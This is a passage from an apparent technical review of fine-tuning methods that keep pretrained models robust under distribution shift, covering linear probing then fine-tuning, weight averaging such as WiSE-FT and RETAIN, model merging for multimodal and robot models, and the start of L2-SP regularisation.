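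If the untrained head is the problem, making it learn faster should also help. On Living-17, raising the head's learning rate tenfold increased OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, about halfway to LP-FT's 82.6%.

### When full fine-tuning does better

The theory assumes good features and a large shift, and full fine-tuning beat the linear probe where either was missing. On the two mildest shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, it was more accurate by 9.6 and 1.8 points. For Living-17, Kumar and colleagues then replaced the pretrained model with an older one that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Both methods became less accurate, but full fine-tuning now led, with 71% OOD accuracy against 66% for the linear probe.

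Feature quality varies between models of the same kind. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with frozen probes on models of brain recordings. Fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. It lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average over all 24, but raised CBraMod's in 19 of 25, with an average change of +5.9 points. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, but its only evidence is accuracy scores, and the experiment did not include LP-FT.

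### How long to train the head

If a probed head fits the training data perfectly, the second stage of LP-FT has no error left to learn from. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, argue that this is often undesirable, because most pretrained features need some adaptation. For small steps, the change in a feature vector $z$ is approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_n \kappa_n \, (\nabla_z q_n)^\top (e_{y_n} - p_n)$$

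Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $\kappa_n$ a measure of how strongly training on example $n$ affects the features in question. The term $\nabla_z q_n$ describes how the head's output depends on the features. The last term is the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities, which Ren and colleagues call the energy. Training the head for longer shrinks the gap, so the features then change less.

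They tested this on a ResNet-50 transferred from ImageNet to STL. Validation accuracy was highest when they stopped training the head before it converged. This was accuracy on in-distribution data, so it does not show that stopping early also helps under shift.

Ren and colleagues tested how much the starting head matters by fine-tuning a small network seven times, each after a different amount of head training, and pairing every fine-tuned feature extractor with every head. The features mostly worked with heads from other runs after longer head training, but not after little or no head training.

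*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a task for which the pretrained network has all the necessary features except one. A linear probe has to fit the labels without the missing feature, so it gives the existing features the wrong weights to compensate. Joint training then starts from those weights, and LP-FT does not reach zero test error.

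They prove that a different schedule works, in which the head learns infinitely faster than the features. The head readjusts continuously while the new feature forms, and the old features stay intact. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension and does not depend on how many features the model already had. Their proof assumes random Gaussian inputs and orthogonal features, and their only experiment is on synthetic data. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues set the head's learning rate to ten times that of the features, and this was less accurate than LP-FT.

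### What accuracy leaves out

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) argue that preventing distortion is not enough to make a model reliable. They compared a linear probe, full fine-tuning and LP-FT on three tasks, measuring accuracy, calibration, resistance to corrupted and adversarial images, and detection of unusual inputs. LP-FT ranked best on ID and OOD accuracy, and best on average over all measures, but full fine-tuning ranked better on adversarial accuracy and on calibration under shift.

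On DomainNet, full fine-tuning was by far the least accurate method under shift, at 45.2% against 79.9% for LP-FT. But on CIFAR-10, where the features had to change most, it did better than LP-FT on nearly every measure. It also separated unusual images from ordinary ones with an AUC of 1.00, against 0.65 for LP-FT.

Trivedi and colleagues think the cause is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest cue that fits the training data. They joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit that usually matched its class, so a model could learn the digit and ignore the picture. If the linear probe relies on such a cue, the model still relies on it after the second stage, which stays close to the probe's solution. Changing the first stage to discourage simple cues, for example by training the head on adversarially perturbed features, somewhat improved accuracy and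 the other measures.

### From images to text

The theory of Kumar and colleagues uses a linear network, and most of their experiments use images. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended both. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a mathematical tool that approximates a network by how its outputs respond to small changes in the weights. In this approximation, fine-tuning changes the features $\phi$ of an input $x$ by

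$$\Delta \phi(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ the starting head, $\delta_i$ the gap between label and prediction on example $i$, and $\Theta(x, x_i)$ a measure of how training on $x_i$ affects the features of $x$. For a linear network, $\Theta$ is zero when $x$ is at right angles to the training data, which reproduces the result that such features don't move.

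Probing has a second benefit, which also follows from the formula. The change in features scales with the size of the head, but the resulting change in the model's output scales with its square, because the features pass through the head again. With a head ten times as large, the same change in output needs only a tenth of the change in features. Probing makes the head much larger. On one dataset of 225 training examples, it raised the head's norm from about 1 to 25, whereas full fine-tuning left it near 1. A large head can make the model overconfident, but Tomihari and Sato corrected most of this by dividing the outputs by a constant fitted on validation data.

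They tested the method on RoBERTa-base, a text-only language model, with a new classification head added. After training it on Amazon reviews, they measured how accurately it classified sentiment in three other text datasets.

| Test set | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | LoRA | Probe, then LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | 83.0 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| Dynasent | 42.7 | 44.3 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 43.4 |
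| SemEval | 50.0 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 55.3 | 48.8 |
| SST-5 | 56.8 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.3 |

The probe was the worst method on two of the three shifted sets, by a wide margin on SST-5. LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by 0.7 points on average under shift, a small difference given that scores varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. Probing before LoRA lowered the average score under shift by 3.5 points. This last result matters for multimodal LLMs because people usually fine-tune them with LoRA.

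### Models that keep their own head

A multimodal LLM already has a head, the output layer that turns the model's last feature vector into a score for every token. Pretraining has fitted it to words such as "yes" and "tumour", and fine-tuning normally keeps it. The lower bound depends on the starting head being far from the correct one, so it has little bearing on this case.

Keeping a good head does not remove distortion altogether. If the head in the two-number example is right, $v = 1$, but the pretrained features are slightly wrong for familiar inputs, $B = (0.8, 1)$, then fine-tuning on the same training point gives the weights (1, 1.09). This corrects the familiar direction but introduces a 9% error in the other, which had been exact. Probing first is worse because the features are frozen, so the head has to rise to 1.25 to fit the training point. The weights become (1, 1.25), a 25%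 error in the second direction, and joint training then has no training error left to correct. When a model starts with a good head, refitting that head to a narrow dataset before fine-tuning can do more damage than fine-tuning from it directly.

Experiments with CLIP provide some evidence on real images. Wortsman and colleagues began full fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot classifier instead of a random head, and their ViT-B/16 model still lost an average of 4.5 points over four shifted sets. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same size from a random head, and it ended 6.8 points lower on those sets. The training recipes also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a bad head explains only part of the loss.

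*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) compares training different parts of a multimodal LLM on one new task at a time. On average, training only the language model raised accuracy on the five new tasks by 31.8 points and lowered it on other tasks by 2.8, with losses ranging from 0 to 7.7 points depending on the new task. Training the whole network raised accuracy on the new tasks by 33.3 points and lowered it on other tasks by 3.2. The losses measure how much the model forgot other abilities, which is related to, but not the same as, its accuracy on a shifted version of the new task.

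### New modules on multimodal LLMs

The theory's conditions hold again when developers attach an untrained part to a multimodal LLM, as they do in many vision-language-action (VLA) models, which learn from demonstrations to control a robot. The language model can't directly produce smooth movements, so developers add a new module that turns its features into actions. According to *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), training the two together in the ordinary way causes a significant loss of pretrained knowledge. The paper proposes blocking the new module's gradient from reaching the language model and training the language model on a separate task, predicting actions as tokens.

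*Wiring Matters* (2026) measures the damage on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, by adding an extra head to a working robot model. The model succeeded on 96.2% of tasks when the head's gradient was blocked from reaching the language model, and on 85.5% when it wasn't. The lower figure is 7.6 points below the same model without the extra head. With the gradient unblocked, success stayed at 100% on tasks where the robot only had to find a unique object. It fell on tasks where the robot needed the instruction to tell possible targets apart, an ability that comes from pretraining on language.

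Preparing the new module before joint training also helps, as LP-FT would suggest. In *APT* (2026), training the action module first improved generalisation in almost all settings and with two other common designs. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) reports that action modules initialised from the pretrained language model's weights had higher success rates than randomly initialised ones at every size of vision and language model compared. Over 128 attempts, the modules initialised from pretrained weights also put about four times as much attention on the instruction text.

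Freezing the language model entirely works poorly for robots. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), frozen features were almost unusable with a small action head, and performance was still limited with a larger one. Pretraining on images and text has not supplied the features that robot control needs, so the language model has to change. The methods above help by controlling which errors change it.

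## Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning

Training the head first changes the course of fine-tuning. Weight averaging leaves fine-tuning alone and alters the finished model, by mixing its weights with those of the starting model. Wortsman and colleagues proposed this for CLIP under the name WiSE-FT, short for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". It has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the starting model, with weights $\theta_0$, in the ordinary way. This gives new weights $\theta_1$.
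2. Average the old and new value of every weight:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ is the share of the fine-tuned weights in the average, so $\alpha = 0$ gives the starting model and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Averaging produces a single network of the same size, so running it takes no more compute than running either of the two models. Trying another $\alpha$ requires no further training.

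The two models must have matching layers, including the head. CLIP meets this condition if fine-tuning starts from its zero-shot classifier, as it did here. A multimodal LLM also meets it if it keeps its own output layer.

### What the average computes

If fine-tuning changes only the head, averaging the weights is the same as running both models and averaging their outputs. With frozen features $Bx$ and heads $v_0$ and $v_1$,

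$$\big((1-\alpha)v_0 + \alpha v_1\big)^\top Bx = (1-\alpha)\,v_0^\top Bx + \alpha\, v_1^\top Bx$$

The two differ once the features change as well. In a model with one feature, the output is the product of a head $v$ and a feature weight $b$. If fine-tuning changes them by $\Delta v$ and $\Delta b$, then the averaged weights give the average of the two outputs minus a correction:

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Delta v\,\Delta b$$

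The correction is tiny when fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, and it grows quickly as the change gets larger. A deep network multiplies many layers together in this way, with nonlinear functions between them, so after a large change the averaged model can behave very differently from both the original and the fine-tuned model.

The two-number example from the previous section shows a case where averaging helps. The table uses the version with pretrained features of (0.8, 1) and compares predictions for a new input, (1, 1), whose correct answer is 2.

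| Model | Head | First feature weight | Fitted weights | Prediction for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 1 | 0.8 | (0.8, 1) | 1.80 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.094 | 0.914 | (1, 1.094) | 2.09 |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 1.047 | 0.857 | (0.897, 1.047) | 1.94 |

The starting model's prediction is too low and the fine-tuned model's is too high, so their average is closer to the correct value than either. Averaging doesn't have this advantage on an input that uses only one of the two numbers. On the training input, (1, 0), the fine-tuned model is exactly right, and averaging introduces a 10% error.

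LoRA makes the method even simpler. The fine-tuned weights are $W + BA$, where $BA$ is now the small low-rank correction, so

$$(1-\alpha)W + \alpha(W + BA) = W + \alpha BA$$

Averaging a LoRA model with its starting model therefore means multiplying the correction by $\alpha$.

### Results on CLIP

Wortsman and colleagues applied this to the CLIP ViT-L/14 model that had lost accuracy on shifted images after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. They tested $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these values.

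| α | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 75.5 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.65 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged model was more accurate than both the starting model and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on each of the five shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, where fine-tuning had reduced accuracy the most, it scored 79.9%, about 2 points above the starting model. Undoing only a fifth of the change to the weights ($\alpha = 0.8$) restored the starting model's accuracy under shift, and the resulting model was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned one.

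When fine-tuning had changed only the linear classifier, averaging at $\alpha = 0.5$ also raised average accuracy under distribution shift, from 72.6% to 75.9%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points. With full fine-tuning, averaging raised ImageNet accuracy.

The same recipe outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data for all seven standard image datasets that Wortsman and colleagues tried, with gains of 0.6 to 2.8 points at $\alpha = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.3%, which halved the number of errors. On six further shifts, including satellite images from new regions and wildlife photographs from new cameras, averaging raised the fine-tuned model's score by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered its score on familiar data by at most 0.3 points.

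The method also works on models other than CLIP. It raised accuracy under shift by more than 7 points for BASIC-L, a larger model of the same type. It also helped an image classifier pretrained on Google's JFT labels. The researchers built a zero-shot classifier for that model by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand. The model needed a higher coefficient, and at $\alpha = 0.8$ its accuracy was 2.2 points above the fine-tuned version's under shift and within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet.

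Averaging also reduces the dependence on training settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which gave good accuracy on ImageNet but poor accuracy under shift. No other learning rate, training length or regularisation they tested did better than fine-tuning at that rate and then varying $\alpha$. Only a more elaborate form of averaging, which keeps a running mean of the weights during training, did as well.

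In 2022, Wortsman and another group of coauthors proposed model soups, which average the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting model. If run $i$ changes the weights by $\Delta_i$, a soup of $m$ models has the weights

$$\theta_0 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i$$

Averaging the weights of $m$ fine-tuned models preserves a change that every run makes but divides a change that only one run makes by $m$. WiSE-FT averages a single fine-tuned model with the starting model, so it shrinks every change by the same factor. Some later papers use "model soup" for any uniform average of two models, including an average with the starting model.

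### Two proposed explanations

Wortsman and colleagues offered one explanation for the case where only the classifier changes and another for full fine-tuning.

When fine-tuning changes only the classifier, averaging the weights also averages the two models' outputs, which helps if the models make different mistakes. The starting and fine-tuned models disagreed, with one of them right, more often than two classifiers trained on separate halves of ImageNet. Their confidence, measured by the margin between a model's highest and second-highest class scores, also differed in a useful way. The fine-tuned model had larger margins on ImageNet, and the starting model had larger margins under shift.

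Suppose the starting model scores a sketch of a lemon 9 for "lemon" and 5 for "orange", while the fine-tuned model scores it 6 and 7. The averages are 7.5 and 6, so the starting model's greater confidence leads to the correct answer. Wortsman and colleagues found that when the two models disagreed, the average matched the starting model's answer more often on four of the five shifted sets. On ImageNet and the similar ImageNet-V2, it matched the fine-tuned model's answer more often.

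Full fine-tuning needs a different argument because averaging weights no longer amounts to averaging outputs. Earlier work had found that averaging two networks trained from different random weights gives accuracy no better than chance. Networks that share part of their training behave differently, and two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can lie at the ends of a straight line in weight space along which the error stays low. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. Wortsman and colleagues found something similar between the starting model and its fine-tuned version. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, and for every $\alpha$, accuracy satisfied

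$$\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_\alpha) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1)$$

where $\theta_\alpha$ is the averaged model. The right-hand side is the accuracy of a crude alternative, which sends each image to the fine-tuned model with probability $\alpha$ and to the starting model otherwise. An average that falls below this line has lost something that neither parent lacks.

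The inequality describes what happened without explaining why. An averaged model can satisfy it without outperforming both of the models it averages, and outperforming both is what makes WiSE-FT useful. The inequality also doesn't show which models will satisfy it or where the best $\alpha$ lies. Wortsman and colleagues list the shape of the error surface, and the link between error on familiar and shifted data, as unsolved problems. They tested only image classification.

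### Language models that answer in text

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, used averaging to repair a different loss, in text-only models fine-tuned on mathematics. Such models often get several attempts at a problem, and a checking program or a majority vote picks the final answer. If a model solves a given problem with probability $\rho$ on one attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

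$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-\rho)^k$$

Fine-tuning raised the single-attempt rate, Pass@1, but after a while lowered Pass@k for larger k. The reason is that the model's attempts became nearly identical. A small example shows how both can happen. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a Pass@1 of 50% and a Pass@4 of 94%. After further training it may solve one problem every time and the other on 10% of attempts. Pass@1 has risen to 55%, but Pass@4 has dropped to 67%, because repeated attempts at the second problem mostly repeat the same mistake. Dang and colleagues express this as an upper bound on the average Pass@k:

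$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Pass@}k] \le 1 - \Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}$$

Higher average accuracy raises the bound, and a wider spread between easy and hard problems lowers it.

One study fine-tuned two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on reworded maths problems. It then averaged each model's final weights equally with those from the end of the first epoch. The averaged models had a higher Pass@1 than the final models and a higher Pass@k than the early ones. On the MATH500 test set, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the final one when a majority vote or a scoring model chose among its attempts. Sampling with more randomness also made the attempts more varied, but it lowered the accuracy of each. The averaged models also improved more steadily in later reinforcement learning and needed less data.

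Only one of the experiments involved a distribution shift. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 worked solutions in maths, science and programming and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Averaging the final weights with those from the third of five epochs again raised both Pass@1 and Pass@k.

These results show that averaging can work in a model that writes long answers token by token. Unlike in WiSE-FT on CLIP, both sets of weights came from the same fine-tuning run, so both models had already learned the task and its answer format. The results therefore provide little evidence about averaging with a model that has had no fine-tuning.

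### Visual questions

Huang and colleagues did average with the original model, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5. They fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a multimodal LLM from Google, on VQAv2 with LoRA, and LLaVA-7B on a tenth of the same data. The table adds the midpoint between the original and fine-tuned models' scores. Averaged CLIP models always scored above the corresponding midpoint.

| Model and test data | Starting | Fine-tuned | Midpoint | Averaged weights |
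|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B, VQAv2 (ID) | 54.4 | 86.3 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| PaliGemma-3B, near OOD | 45.7 | 75.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| PaliGemma-3B, far OOD | 20.1 | 37.8 | 28.9 | 33.9 |
| PaliGemma-3B, all OOD | 37.2 | 62.6 | 49.9 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-7B, VQAv2 (ID) | 3.3 | 72.5 | 37.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-7B, near OOD | 3.4 | 60.1 | 31.8 | 43.3 |
| LLaVA-7B, far OOD | 0.7 | 28.7 | 14.7 | 9.1 |

Both models performed worse with weight averaging than with plain fine-tuning, on both familiar and shifted questions. PaliGemma scored 14.9 points lower on VQAv2 and 9.2 points lower on the OOD average.

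Huang and colleagues give two reasons. Fine-tuning had not reduced accuracy under shift, so there was no loss to repair, and the fine-tuned model was not linearly connected to the starting one. PaliGemma's scores do not support the second reason. Its averaged weights scored above the midpoint between the starting and fine-tuned models' scores on VQAv2 and on eight of the nine OOD sets. The exception was VQA-CE, where they scored 48.7% against a midpoint of 51.2%. PaliGemma therefore mostly met the criterion for linear connectivity that Wortsman and colleagues used for CLIP, though only one point on the path was tested.

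The more likely problem is the size of the gap between the two parent models. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged model has to exceed the midpoint of the parents' scores by half that gap to match the better parent. For PaliGemma under shift, half the gap is 12.7 points, and the averaged model exceeded the midpoint by 3.6. CLIP's fine-tuned model trailed its starting model by only 4.8 points under shift, so the averaged model needed to exceed the midpoint by 2.4 points to match the starting model, and it exceeded it by 5.9.

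Averaging does seem to work poorly for LLaVA on the far OOD sets, where the averaged model scored below the midpoint of the original and fine-tuned models' scores. But LLaVA's scores before fine-tuning are hard to interpret. A score of 3.3% probably reflects its tendency to answer in sentences more than poor vision, because the scoring rule requires a match with people's short answers.

Results for other values of $\alpha$ would settle whether a milder correction helps, but the three known points suggest little gain. A parabola through PaliGemma's OOD averages at $\alpha = 0$, 0.5 and 1 is still rising at $\alpha = 1$. A parabola for the far OOD sets alone peaks near $\alpha = 0.94$, less than a tenth of a point above the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Accuracy may not follow a parabola, so a useful mixture could still exist between 0.5 and 1.

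A related method has helped multimodal LLMs with questions in other languages. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VFA*, took the text-only language model inside a multimodal LLM, as it was before any training on images. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 multilingual text examples and added the resulting change in weights to the multimodal model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{multimodal}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{text-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{text-only}})$$

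The vision encoder and projector were unchanged. Li and colleagues also tried two other formulas for combining the changes, and used a separate test set to choose the formula and $\alpha$. The table shows the average score on six multilingual tests with images, along with the result of fine-tuning the multimodal model directly on text.

| Model | Starting | Direct text fine-tuning | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
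| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.3 | 34.4 | 48.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | 34.4 | 37.5 | 45.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 34.2 | 30.8 | 40.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 46.9 | 46.4 | 49.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 45.8 | 44.9 | 46.3 |

The merged models improved on average in all five cases, while direct fine-tuning lowered the average in four. Merging lowered the score on 8 of the 30 combinations of model and test, though never by much more than a point. A large part of the gain came from MaRVL, a test in which the model decides whether a statement about two pictures is true. Merging raised Idefics3's score on MaRVL from 26.5% to 62.7%, while direct text fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-VL's from 53.5% to 0%. Both 0% and 26.5% are below what guessing would give, which suggests that the models had failed to answer in a usable form and that merging partly fixed this.

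This experiment merges two models derived from the same earlier model, as in a model soup, and neither is the other's starting point. The merge improved answers about images even though one of the models had never been trained on images.

### Robots in changed scenes

Outside image classification, the clearest success for averaging with the starting model is in robot control. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call their version RETAIN in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*. They started with π₀-FAST-DROID, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that had already learned many tasks on the same type of robot arm. They fine-tuned it on about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard, or about 100 of putting plates in a rack, all recorded in one place. Then they tested it there and in scenes with different backgrounds, objects and camera positions.

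The standard methods compared with RETAIN were fine-tuning on the new task alone, mixing in some of the original training data, LoRA, and freezing the language model. These had success rates of about 70 to 80% in the familiar setting but only 30 to 50% in the changed scenes, where RETAIN reached more than 60% on the plates and close to 80% on the whiteboard. RETAIN also did as well as the starting model on 44 other tasks that the robot could already perform.

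These percentages include credit for partial success. On the whiteboard task, a robot that only picks up the eraser earns 0.2 and one that erases at least 90% of the text earns 1. Each score comes from ten attempts, so small differences mean little, but RETAIN's lead in the changed scenes is large enough to be credible.

The researchers chose $\alpha$ from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 by testing on one changed scene, then used that value for two others. The best value was 0.5 in three of the four cases and 0.75 in the fourth. This is fairer than picking the best $\alpha$ on the test scenes, but it requires some shifted data, which many users won't have.

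RETAIN also worked on the simulated LIBERO tasks, but with a smaller lead. The starting model almost never succeeded on the three new tasks. Averages with a low $\alpha$ also failed, and the best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.7 and 0.9. Yadav and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to a less capable starting model, which was trained on 5,300 demonstrations in 117 scenes. The model for the real robot was trained on 76,000 demonstrations in 564 scenes, along with other data.

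They tested this explanation by repeating the plate task with three starting models, pretrained on 20,000 recorded episodes, the full set of about 76,000, and the full set plus a large private collection. Averaging made about the same difference in the familiar scene for all three, but its advantage in changed scenes grew with the amount of pretraining data. The benefit therefore seems to come from general skills in the starting model that fine-tuning on one scene would otherwise weaken.

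In simulation, they also gave the vision encoder, the language model and the action module separate coefficients. On one task, the best combination used a coefficient of 0.8 for the language model and kept the fine-tuned vision encoder and action module unchanged. On all three tasks, averaging only the language model did about as well as averaging everything. This fits the experiments in the previous section, where training a new action module harmed the robot through its language model.

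Averaging could also add skills one after another. After learning the plate task, the researchers averaged, fine-tuned the averaged model on the whiteboard task and averaged again. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the two changes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the final weights are

$$\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_2$$

so the second average does not dilute the first skill any further. The model did better on both tasks than one fine-tuned twice on a mixture of new and original data.

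Stopping the training early would not produce the same model as averaging. Yadav and colleagues compared the direction in which the weights moved over successive blocks of 100 training steps. The directions differed widely, so training had followed a curved path that did not pass through the averaged weights. Lower learning rates were not a substitute for averaging either. In a simulated task, they preserved more of the old skills but gave worse results in changed scenes. The researchers suggest that ordinary training stops at the edge of a region of good weights and that averaging moves the model towards the middle, but they say they do not fully understand why it works.

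RETAIN also failed in some trials. In one, the arm picked up the eraser and then dropped it on the whiteboard. In another, it kept trying to grasp a plate until time ran out.

### Merging a robot model with its ancestor

A multimodal LLM fine-tuned to control a robot usually loses most of its ability to describe images and answer questions. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tried to recover this ability by merging the robot model with the multimodal LLM it came from. They tested two robot models derived from PaliGemma-3B. π₀-FAST outputs actions as tokens, and π₀.₅ outputs continuous movements. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2 and the average success rate on three LIBERO suites, both in percent.

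| Model | VQAv2 | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 53.8 | 0 |
| π₀-FAST | 9.9 | 80.0 |
| Average with π₀-FAST, α = 0.3 | 32.4 | 0 |
| Average with π₀-FAST, α = 0.5 | 21.7 | 0 |
| Average with π₀-FAST, α = 0.7 | 15.3 | 0 |
| Average with π₀-FAST, α = 0.9 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| π₀-FAST, one coefficient per component | 28.9 | 71.4 |
| π₀.₅ | 8.2 | 91.3 |
| π₀.₅, one coefficient per layer | 38.2 | 4.3 |
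| π₀.₅, one coefficient per component | 48.7 | 90.2 |

No uniform average was useful. Giving the ancestor even a tenth of the weight in the average cut robot success from 80% to about 12%. Question answering scored below a straight line between the two parents' scores at every $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it scored 21.7%, while the midpoint of the parents' scores was 31.9%.

Aissi and colleagues replaced the single coefficient with many. For each weight matrix they took the change $\Delta$ that robot training had made and split it by singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple parts in order of size:

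$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{ancestor}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the size of part $k$, and $u_k v_k^\top$ is its direction. They then learned every $\alpha_k$ by gradient descent, keeping both parents' weights frozen. The training objective rewarded good captions and correct robot actions, and penalised outputs that strayed from either parent's. The model has about three billion weights, but training fitted only about 380,000 coefficients, using 5,000 examples of each kind and about three hours on one GPU.

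For π₀.₅, this restored most of the question-answering ability with almost no loss in robot success. Recovery was only partial for π₀-FAST, perhaps because that model produces words and actions through the same output layer. Dividing the weights more finely than by layer was essential. Learning one coefficient per layer with the same objective restored some of the language ability, but robot success collapsed.

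The learned coefficients show why. They were close to zero for the largest parts of the change and rose to between 0.65 and 0.8 for the smaller ones. For π₀.₅, the 200 largest parts of each matrix had an average coefficient of exactly zero. Robot control did not need the largest changes, which had caused much of the damage to language, but depended on many small ones. A uniform coefficient of 0.7 keeps most of the harmful changes and weakens all of the necessary ones.

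The learned merge addresses a different question from RETAIN. Aissi and colleagues took the data for learning the coefficients from LIBERO and tested robot control there. They also tested it on a second simulated benchmark, with coefficients that kept 49 to 78% success on five of the six combinations of model and task. They did not test whether the merged model copes better with changed scenes than its robot parent. Their method also needs training data for both abilities, unlike a single $\alpha$.

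### What averaging needs in order to help

Averaging can help even when the starting model does the task poorly. On the two WILDS datasets, satellite images and wildlife photographs, zero-shot CLIP scored under 30%, but Wortsman and colleagues still gained 3.5 and 6.2 points under shift over fine-tuning alone by averaging at $\alpha = 0.5$. In the simulated robot tasks that Yadav and colleagues used, the starting model almost always failed, but mixing in a small share of its weights still helped. These results contradict a natural reading of the PaliGemma result, that both models must already be able to do the task. The result can be read that way because PaliGemma trailed its fine-tuned version by about 25 points under shift, whereas CLIP had started out strong on ImageNet.

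The WILDS results also suggest that averaging can help even when fine-tuning has raised accuracy under shift. Fine-tuning raised CLIP's scores by more than 20 points on both datasets, so to beat the fine-tuned model, the averaged weights at $\alpha = 0.5$ had to score more than ten points above the midpoint between the original and fine-tuned models' scores. They did so on both datasets, while PaliGemma's averaged weights scored 3.6 points above the midpoint. Nobody has explained this difference. PaliGemma was fine-tuned with LoRA and generated its answers, while CLIP was fully fine-tuned and chose among fixed labels, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these factors.

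The evidence supports the requirement that weights between those of the two models still give a working model. They did for CLIP, for PaliGemma fine-tuned on questions, and for a robot model fine-tuned on a new robot task, but not for PaliGemma and its robot descendants. Robot training had changed PaliGemma's weights a lot. Aissi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between matching weight matrices, which is 1 for matrices that point in the same direction, and found about 0.8 to 0.85 in the early layers and 0.65 to 0.7 in the last ones. The correction term in the one-feature model grows with the size of such changes, which could explain the failure. But the robot descendants also had a kind of output that PaliGemma had never produced, and this could be the cause instead. By contrast, RETAIN's starting model could already move the arm, even where it failed at the particular task.

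For averaging to help, the starting model must also contribute something useful on the shifted data. The best evidence comes from the three versions of the plate experiment, where the gain from averaging grew as pretraining became broader, while performance in the familiar scene barely changed. A starting model can have such general skills and still score near zero on the task itself.

The best $\alpha$ depends on the pair of models being averaged. CLIP did best under shift at 0.35, the real robot at 0.5 to 0.75, and the simulated robot, whose starting model was weakest, at 0.7 to 0.9. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 for people who know nothing about the shift they will face. For CLIP, 0.5 scored within half a point of the best value, but for PaliGemma it scored 9 points worse than no averaging. Users can detect such a loss only by testing on data from outside the fine-tuning set.

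## Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model

Whereas weight averaging moves a model back towards its original weights after fine-tuning, the methods in this section act during training. Some limit how far the weights can move, some penalise changes in the model's outputs, and another keeps the pretraining objective.

### Staying close in weights

The simplest method is L2-SP ("SP" stands for starting point), which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed in 2018. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$:

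$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tilde{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

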